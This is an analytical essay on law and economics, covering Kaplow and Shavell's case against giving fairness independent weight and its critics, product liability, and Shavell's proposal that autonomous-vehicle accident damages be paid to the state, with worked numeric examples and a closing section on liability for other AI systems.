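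Kaplow and Shavell (1999) put this formally in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*. If Uᵢ(x) is the well-being of person i in situation x, a welfarist ranks situations by a function of everyone's well-being, F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). Someone who gives fairness independent weight uses F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x), x), in which a feature of the situation can matter even if it affects nobody's well-being.

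Their best-known argument is that any such weight can lead to a rule that makes everyone worse off. This would violate the Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is preferable to another if everyone is better off under it. Suppose that all drivers are alike and equally likely to injure or be injured. Each has a well-being of 100 under the negligence rule and 90 under strict liability. An analyst who believes that only wrongdoers should pay adds 5 points to the negligence rule for fairness. If the cost of running the negligence rule rises until each driver's well-being under it is 88, everyone would be better off under strict liability. But the analyst scores the negligence rule at 93 and still chooses it. A smaller bonus for fairness would narrow the range of costs over which this happens but not eliminate it.

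Kaplow and Shavell accept that real policies almost never help or harm everyone at once. They treat the case of identical people as a test of principle and ask "to whom one is being fair if every individual is made worse off". They also argue that the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the idea of choosing principles without knowing one's place in society all require people to imagine themselves in such a case.

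In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, an essay replying to three critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) stress that the book does not rest on this argument alone. They also find that principles of fairness lack a convincing rationale. Corrective justice requires wrongdoers to compensate victims but needs a separate theory to define who is a wrongdoer. Defenders of retributive justice, the principle that punishment should fit the crime, tend to fall back on metaphors such as restoring a moral balance.

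Kaplow and Shavell attribute the appeal of these principles to social norms. Children learn to keep promises because the habit makes everyday life go better, and as adults they bring the same feeling to debates about contract law. But a legal system has features that private life lacks, such as high litigation costs, so a norm that works well among friends may be a poor guide for courts.

### Objections and replies

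The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, whom Kaplow and Shavell name among their opponents, admired the book's detailed studies of legal rules but thought its central argument failed. Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, calls that argument a tautology. If fairness means whatever does not serve well-being, then pursuing it will of course sometimes reduce well-being. Pursuing well-being will also sometimes reduce fairness, as when punishing an innocent person would reassure the public. Kaplow and Shavell therefore need a reason why well-being matters more, and Coleman finds none in the book.

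He doubts that they could supply one. Satisfying people's preferences is not obviously valuable when they want things that are bad for them. He argues that well-being makes more sense as a goal if it includes an interest in running one's own life and in protection from people who disregard the interests of others, but that those interests also explain why fairness matters. He adds that if explaining what causes people to believe in fairness discredits that belief, a similar explanation would discredit their belief in welfare.

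Kaplow and Shavell had already conceded that the general conflict is a tautology, but they think it is worth spelling out because legal scholars who appeal to fairness seldom mention what is given up for it. They also have a partial answer to Coleman's last point. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein made a similar objection in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (2004), and Kaplow and Shavell replied in *Notes on Welfarist Versus Deontological Principles* (2004) that their explanation cannot simply be reversed. For each norm, they had tried to show that it exists because it serves well-being and to explain why it misleads in court. This may explain why a particular intuition is unreliable, but it does not answer Coleman's demand for a reason to value well-being alone.

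Ripstein also objected that identical people are unrealistic and that corrective justice concerns two people in different roles, a wrongdoer and a victim. The reply to this is stronger, because everyone can take each role once, so the roles differ while the people remain alike. In 2001, Kaplow and Shavell also published a general proof of the conflict that does not require identical people.

To get around the proof, the legal scholars Howard Chang and Richard Craswell suggested following fairness except where it would make everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell answer that this produces inconsistent rankings. Suppose two people have well-being of 10 and 10 under rule A, 9 and 13 under rule B, and 11 and 11 under rule C, and that A is the fairest rule and C the least fair. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, helps one person and hurts the other, so the fairer rule ranks higher, which puts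 A above B and B above C. But both people are better off under C than under A, so C ranks above A, and the compromise leaves no best rule. This seems a serious defect in a theory meant to rank every policy, though perhaps a smaller one for a judge who only has to choose between two.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber raised another objection to welfarism in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?* (2003). He points out that most policies help some people and hurt others, so the result depends on how an analyst combines the gains and losses, whether by adding them up or by giving more weight to the worst off. Well-being cannot settle that choice, because nobody can say which policy produces more social welfare without first choosing how to combine individual welfare. Society therefore needs to start with some principle of fairness and a fair procedure for agreeing on it. Simple addition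 also requires a way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and Farber thinks nobody has found one that is both morally convincing and practical.

Kaplow and Shavell ask only whether anything besides well-being should count, and say their thesis does not depend on how gains and losses are combined. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful, because two welfarists who give different weight to the well-being of the poor can disagree about almost any rule that creates losers. The Pareto argument shows that giving fairness independent weight can make everyone worse off, which even supporters of fairness may not want. But it doesn't establish that fairness is worthless when some people gain and others lose, unless one accepts that the conclusion for identical people should apply to every other case.

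### Redistribution and the income tax

Kaplow and Shavell attack fairness but still care about the distribution of income, because an additional dollar usually does more for a poor person's well-being than for a rich person's. They think courts should leave redistribution to the tax system, as they argued in their 1994 article *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient Than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income*. Suppose a rule made high earners pay double damages for accidents. It would make a high income less attractive, as a tax would, but it would also make high earners drive too little or too cautiously. An income tax that raised the same amount would discourage work about as much without affecting their driving.

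An obvious objection is that the legislature may never pass the tax. Coleman makes a similar point about Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. He argues that compensation nobody pays does not justify the losers' losses.

This objection returned in October 2026, when three critics of law and economics disputed a claim that the field had moved on from its focus on efficiency. In *Wherein Lies Contemporary Law and Economics?*, Bush, Glick and Lozada (2026) reviewed twelve textbooks and found that all treat Kaldor-Hicks efficiency as central and many leave equity to income taxes. They argue that the standard favours the rich because it measures gains by what people would pay, which depends on what they have.

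The criticism applies only in part to Shavell, whose treatise is not among the twelve. He judges rules by well-being rather than willingness to pay, which Farber considers a clear improvement on Kaldor-Hicks. But if judges ignore distribution and the legislature does nothing about it, a more generous theory does not help the poor.

### The case against product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Shavell had doubts about it well before his best-known article on the subject. In the 2003 draft, he argued that firms already have a reason to make safe products, because customers who learn of a danger will buy less or demand a lower price. He admitted that customers are never perfectly informed, but thought they often know enough for liability to add little. He could cite only limited evidence. In 1988, George Priest, a Yale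 law professor, had found no sign in aggregate statistics that litigation affected rates of injury or death. A 1996 survey by Dewees, Duff and Trebilcock found little evidence that strict product liability had brought worthwhile gains in safety.

Shavell and Polinsky, an economist at Stanford Law School, developed these doubts into a full argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that market pressure and safety regulation already limit the risks of many widely sold products, so liability may do little to make them safer. The courts are also an expensive way to compensate victims, many of whom have insurance that covers part of their losses. They concluded that product liability is often not worth its cost, especially where markets and regulators are strong.

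The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. They also argued that tort law does more than deter and compensate, because it also gives injured people a way to hold a wrongdoer to account. Polinsky and Shavell defended their view in a rejoinder, listed in Harvard Law School's *Publications* (2023) as *A Skeptical Attitude about Product Liability* Is *Justified*.

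The disagreement about accountability repeats the one over fairness. For Shavell, a victim's chance to confront a manufacturer in court counts only to the extent that people value it, and they might not value it enough to cover the legal bills. The disagreement about safety is empirical, and there are too few studies finding no effect to give either side strong support. An improvement in a few dangerous products could easily fail to show up in aggregate accident rates. The high cost of litigation is better established, but it can justify abolishing liability only for products where the lost deterrence would be small.

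Even in 2003, Shavell limited the argument to a firm's own customers. People who live near a factory cannot punish it for an explosion by buying less from it, so without liability the firm has no market incentive to protect them.

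## Liability when vehicles drive themselves

In his paper on autonomous vehicles, Shavell looks for a liability rule for a world where most vehicles drive themselves. He cites forecasts that this will happen between the late 2030s and the 2060s. Mechanical failures, bad roads, pedestrians' mistakes and software errors would still cause accidents, but today's main rule for road accidents, which depends on whether a driver was at fault, could not be applied without drivers. People in other cars have no more influence over the safety of a self-driving car than neighbours have over that of a factory, because they do not choose which model its owner buys.

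Shavell proposes strict liability to the state, under which whoever causes harm pays for it in full, but to the state rather than the victim. He makes the same proposal in the 2019 working paper and in the version published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020. In the working paper, he assumes that all vehicles are autonomous and calls driver fault irrelevant. In the abstract of the published version, he more cautiously describes vehicles as "predominantly autonomous" and driver fault as "largely irrelevant".

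### Two cars collide

Suppose two people each lose $25,000 when their cars collide, so the accident costs society $50,000. Without liability, each bears only their own $25,000 loss. Under ordinary strict liability, they pay each other $25,000, the payments cancel out, and each still bears only $25,000. If each pays $25,000 to the state instead, neither is compensated, so each bears a $25,000 loss plus a $25,000 payment, which is the full cost of the accident.

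To see why this matters, say that A travels 10,000 miles a year and B 15,000, and that their cars come close enough to collide 50 times. If A's car costs $30,000, each encounter carries a 0.3 per cent risk of an accident, which makes 0.15 accidents a year. A safer car costs $1,000 more and lowers the risk to 0.25 per cent, preventing 0.025 accidents. Society saves 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250, so the safer car is worth buying. But without liability, or under ordinary strict liability, A saves only 0.025 × $25,000 = $625 and buys the cheaper one. Paying the state raises A's saving to $1,250. (The example sets the price of the car against one year's accidents, and its risks are far higher than real ones.)

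A's choice of mileage has the same flaw. Another 1,000 miles in the cheaper car would add 0.015 accidents, which would cost society $750 but A only $375. If those miles are worth $500 to A, A will travel them, and society will lose a net $250.

In general, let y be A's mileage, b(y) its benefit, x the price of A's car, which stands for its safety, and h the loss to each side in an accident. If other cars have safety x̂ and travel ŷ miles, A has kyŷ encounters, where k is a constant, and each leads to an accident with probability q(x, x̂). Without liability, A chooses x and y to maximise

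b(y) − x − kyŷq(x, x̂)h.

The calculation for society uses 2h instead of h, because in every accident where A loses h, someone else also loses h. If A must also pay h to the state, A bears the full 2h, so A's best choice is also the best for society, given what everyone else does.

### What manufacturers pass on

Many legal scholars would make manufacturers strictly liable for self-driving car accidents. Shavell argues that accident risks would then be the same as with no liability. Competing manufacturers have to recover the damages they expect to pay, and he expects them to do so by charging a mileage fee. At 0.015 accidents per 1,000 miles and $25,000 per accident, the fee is $375 per 1,000 miles. If a manufacturer raised the price of the car instead, a buyer would travel another 1,000 miles even for a benefit of only $100, although those miles would cost the manufacturer $375 in expected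 damages. The price of the car would have to cover that cost, so buyers do better with the fee.

A pays the fee but receives compensation after an accident, so an accident still costs A $25,000. A manufacturer that must compensate victims has no more reason to build safe cars than one that owes nothing. Shavell explains that without liability, buyers bear their own losses and will pay more for a safer car. Liability replaces this pressure from customers with equal pressure from the courts. If manufacturers pay the state instead, both pressures apply. For every 1,000 miles, A then pays $375 in fees and expects $375 in uncompensated losses, for a total of the full $750.

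A fault rule can secure safe cars. Suppose that a manufacturer pays for harm to the other car only if its own car falls short of the $31,000 standard, and that everyone else's car meets it. With the $30,000 car, A pays $3,750 in mileage fees for the year and expects to lose another $3,750 in accidents. With the $31,000 car, A pays $1,000 more for the car and expects to lose $3,125, but pays no fee. Meeting the standard therefore saves A $3,375. But another 1,000 miles then costs A only $312.50, while it costs society $625, so A travels too much. This is the weakness over activity levels that Shavell had found in the negligence rule in 1980. (In the formal model, the error can occasionally go the other way, because people who travel more must buy safer cars, which also protects others.)

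Product liability, which compensates a car's own buyer, does not ensure safety. The maker of a substandard car compensates the buyer but recovers the money through the fee, so the two cancel out. The buyer therefore chooses the cheaper car, at a total of $33,750, over the safer one, at $34,125.

| Rule | A's cost per accident | Safety | Mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | Too low | Too high |
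| Strict liability of owners or manufacturers | $25,000 | Too low | Too high |
| Fault rule that pays the other car | $25,000 if A's car meets the standard | Right | Usually too high |
| Product liability that pays the buyer | $25,000 | Too low | Too high |
| Strict liability to the state | $50,000 | Right | Right |

The fault rule would also require courts to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, how cars should communicate, and how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material.

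### How far the assumptions hold

Ordinary strict liability changes nothing only if both sides lose the same amount. Shavell also considers losses of $25,000 and $20,000, where strict liability makes each party bear the other's loss instead of its own, still about half of the total. But his conclusion that incentives stay much the same is weaker when one side nearly always loses more. If a truck loses $1,000 and a small car $49,000, the truck's owner bears $1,000 without liability and $49,000 under strict liability. Ordinary strict liability then gives the truck's owner almost as strong an incentive as paying the state would, but it leaves the car's owner with little reason to buy safety or travel less.

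Shavell also assumes that buyers know how safe each model is, which he thinks reasonable if independent bodies evaluate cars that sell in large numbers. Much of his case against manufacturer liability depends on this assumption. If buyers could not tell a safe car from a dangerous one, they would not pay extra for safety, and a manufacturer without liability would have little reason to provide it. Ordinary manufacturer liability would then help considerably. Even payments to the state would be too weak an incentive, because the manufacturer would bear only the $25,000 it owed and face no pressure from customers over the other $25,000. The dispute over product liability was also partly about whether buyers know how safe products are.

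Information about driverless taxis, or robotaxis, is fairly good. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites disclosures by the robotaxi company Waymo that its vehicles had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. It also describes studies comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. The first, covering 3.8 million miles, found that Waymo had substantially fewer claims for both injuries and property damage. Someone choosing between two new models from other makers would have much less information.

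### When one company owns both cars

Shavell leaves rental out of his model and assumes that A and B are strangers who make their choices separately. He notes that if they were the only people in the world and decided together, they would pay $100,000 under the rule for a $50,000 accident, and would tend to spend too much on safety and travel too little. Applying this to robotaxis is an inference that Shavell does not draw, but it matters if a few companies come to own most of the cars on the road.

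If one company owns both cars and bears all the losses, including its passengers' injuries, it already loses the full $50,000 without any liability and has the right incentives. Paying the state would add $25,000 for each car, so the company would spend up to $2,500 on a precaution that saves society $1,250. To avoid this, the state could charge a fleet owner only for losses that fall on outsiders.

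Let s be the chance that the other car in a collision belongs to the same fleet. A collision costs the company $25,000 × (1 + s) on average without liability, and $50,000 × (1 + s) if it pays the state for both cars. If s is 40 per cent, these come to $35,000 and $70,000, while the true cost is $50,000. When s is above one third, the company overpays under Shavell's rule without an exemption by more than it underpays when there is no liability.

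In 2026, s is still small because most vehicles around a robotaxi have human drivers, but fleet ownership is already common. According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Waymo sells rides in its own fleet and accepts liability as the legal operator in every market, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics. Passengers buy trips, not cars, so they would pay a mileage fee through their fares. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers have started to charge in a similar way.

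Victims still receive compensation, usually backed by an insurer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of insurance cover for driverless testing. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* that Waymo has partnered with Allianz, a large insurer, for its European business. Responsibility is less clear when a private owner sits behind the wheel. Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

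### Unpaid victims and hidden accidents

Many lawyers and members of the public think the main purpose of damages is to compensate the victim. Shavell replies that first-party insurance against injury and property loss is widespread and, as he had argued before, compensates victims more cheaply than the courts do. This is a good answer for people who have such insurance, but it is less satisfactory for an injured pedestrian with no cover for lost earnings, who would get nothing while the state collected the damages.

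Paying the state also gives people a reason to hide accidents. If A and B kept quiet about their collision, they would save $50,000 between them. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, add that victims who receive nothing have no incentive to sue. Shavell replies that autonomous cars will record their movements electronically and that the state can require reports from those records. He doubts that the rule would suit accidents in general, partly because people could conceal accidents that leave no such records. In many other kinds of accident, one side also suffers most of the harm, so ordinary strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence may work tolerably well.

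American regulators already require companies to report some crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 that Waymo filed under a federal order. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, shortly before 3 a.m. when an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and struck it from behind. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Reports like this support Shavell's reply, although under his rule the company that files the report would also owe damages.

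The Scottsdale crash also shows how far the rule departs from ordinary ideas of responsibility. In Shavell's model, a car's owner or maker is liable for any accident that would not have happened without that car, with no defences. Waymo would therefore owe the state for the injuries of a driver who ran into its stationary car. That makes some sense as a charge for putting another car on the road, but few people would see it as damages for wrongdoing. Shavell admits that calling such a payment "liability" is a minor abuse of language.

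### Wagner's question and the 1990 precedent

The German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, considers the proposal so "outlandish" that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He is more interested in whether the theory is right. If efficiency requires leaving victims uncompensated, he writes, liability systems have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. He ends his two-page outline by asking, without answering, whether damages must go to the government for incentives to be ideal.

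The example suggests a partial answer. For A and B to bear $50,000 each, their combined loss must be $100,000, but the accident does only $50,000 of harm. The other $50,000 must therefore go to someone else. That recipient need not be the state, and the victims could still be compensated. A and B could each pay $50,000 into a fund and receive $25,000 back, which would leave each of them $50,000 worse off, counting the harm, as Shavell's rule does. The usual arrangement fails because each party's payment goes to the other, so no money leaves the pair.

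Wagner also points to an earlier version of the idea by Finsinger and Pauly, who proposed in *The Double Liability Rule* (1990) leaving all losses uncompensated and fining each party the amount of the other's loss. They also considered accidents with more than two parties and people who dislike risk, both of which Shavell leaves out of his formal model. Shavell does not cite them in his working paper. He credits the economist William Vickrey with stating in 1968 the principle that each driver should bear the whole harm, and notes that the economist Jerry Green and his own 1987 book had mentioned the advantages of paying the state. Shavell's new contributions are the application to autonomous vehicles, whose records might make the rule workable, and the argument that manufacturer liability fails.

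### Rival schemes

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two law professors whom Shavell thanks for comments, want manufacturers to finance a compensation scheme for people injured by automated vehicles. Victims would not have to prove a defect. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they compare the change to the adoption of workers' compensation, which replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries and which, they say, almost nobody wants to undo. By Shavell's reasoning, such a scheme would charge too little for each accident. If manufacturers paid in only what victims received, A's mileage fee would again be based on $25,000 per accident. But the scheme would ensure that injured people were paid, a task Shavell leaves to private insurance.

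Guerra and colleagues propose that careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and that the manufacturer compensate the victim if both were careful. This would give victims a reason to sue and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer designs. But their model excludes robots that work without human control, the kind Shavell considers. The two proposals are alternatives mainly for the transition period, when people still share control.

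Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, describe Shavell's rule as effectively a Pigouvian tax, a charge for the harm that an activity does to others. They doubt that roads will carry only autonomous cars soon, or perhaps ever, because pedestrians, cyclists and other people will still use them. In their simulations of mixed traffic, human drivers may take less care as the cars around them become safer. On mixed traffic in general, Shavell argues that his rule would work for any mix of vehicles, including those with human drivers. If human drivers stayed under a fault rule while liability for autonomous cars was paid to the state, the human drivers would take proper care but still drive too much.

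In mixed traffic, ordinary damages might come close to Shavell's result for robotaxi companies. Suppose a company had to pay for all the harm its cars did to others but could recover its own losses only from negligent drivers. It would then bear the full $50,000 whenever one of its cars collided with a careful driver, without paying anything to the state. The careful driver would still have too little reason to drive less, because the company would cover the driver's losses.

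*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) also studies roads that human-driven and autonomous cars share. The paper finds that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers is better than negligence and encourages more efficient investment in the technology. It also recommends that users of autonomous cars pay a third party after an accident, to limit how much they travel. This is close to Shavell's idea, except that the third party need not be the state.

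Other scholars would keep the existing rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on the legal scholar Richard Epstein's 1980 argument that the law should stay constant as society changes. Dickinson argues that product liability already covers badly designed cars and that negligence covers people who misuse semi-autonomous ones. He accepts that some cases are hard, such as when a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and nobody can trace the error to a particular decision by a programmer. Courts could leave the loss with a victim who cannot prove a wrong, or extend strict liability.

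Neither option would correct the incentives in Shavell's two-car example. But Dickinson mainly worries that when governments write special rules for a technology, those rules will favour established companies and go out of date. Shavell's model does not address this, because it compares existing law with a new rule that the state applies correctly. Shavell's case is therefore stronger as an account of the ideal charge than as advice to a legislature that might get the charge wrong.

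### From cars to other AI

Recent models of AI liability tend to test ideas close to Shavell's proposal more than the proposal itself. Langlais and Li (2025) model a monopoly that makes robots that can work autonomously or under human control. They find that the best combination of liability rules depends on the size of the market, and that extensive use of strict liability is never best. This is a reason not to assume that strict liability is always best for AI, but it does not refute Shavell, who assumes competing manufacturers and accidents in which both sides suffer losses.

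*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contains a close parallel to the mileage fee. In its model, a company provides an AI system to other firms and charges for each token, the unit of text that such systems process. If the provider becomes liable for accidents at those firms, it may raise its fees. In one case, only the fees change, and safety investment and profits stay the same. In other cases, the effect depends on the nature of the safety costs. As with cars, knowing who pays the damages first is not enough to predict how liability affects safety.

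Writing on the most advanced AI systems also cites Shavell's older work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) refers readers to him for a theoretical introduction and supports strict but limited liability for AI developers in a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. A limit on liability affects incentives much as an injurer's inability to pay full damages does, so by the logic of Shavell's 1984 paper it strengthens the case for safety regulation.

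The argument for paying damages to the state applies less easily to chatbots. In a car crash, both sides usually suffer harm, and the compensation each receives offsets part of the cost it should bear. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the developer suffers no matching injury, so compensating the victim in full would already make the developer bear the cost of the whole harm, as long as the victim can prove the cause and the developer can pay.
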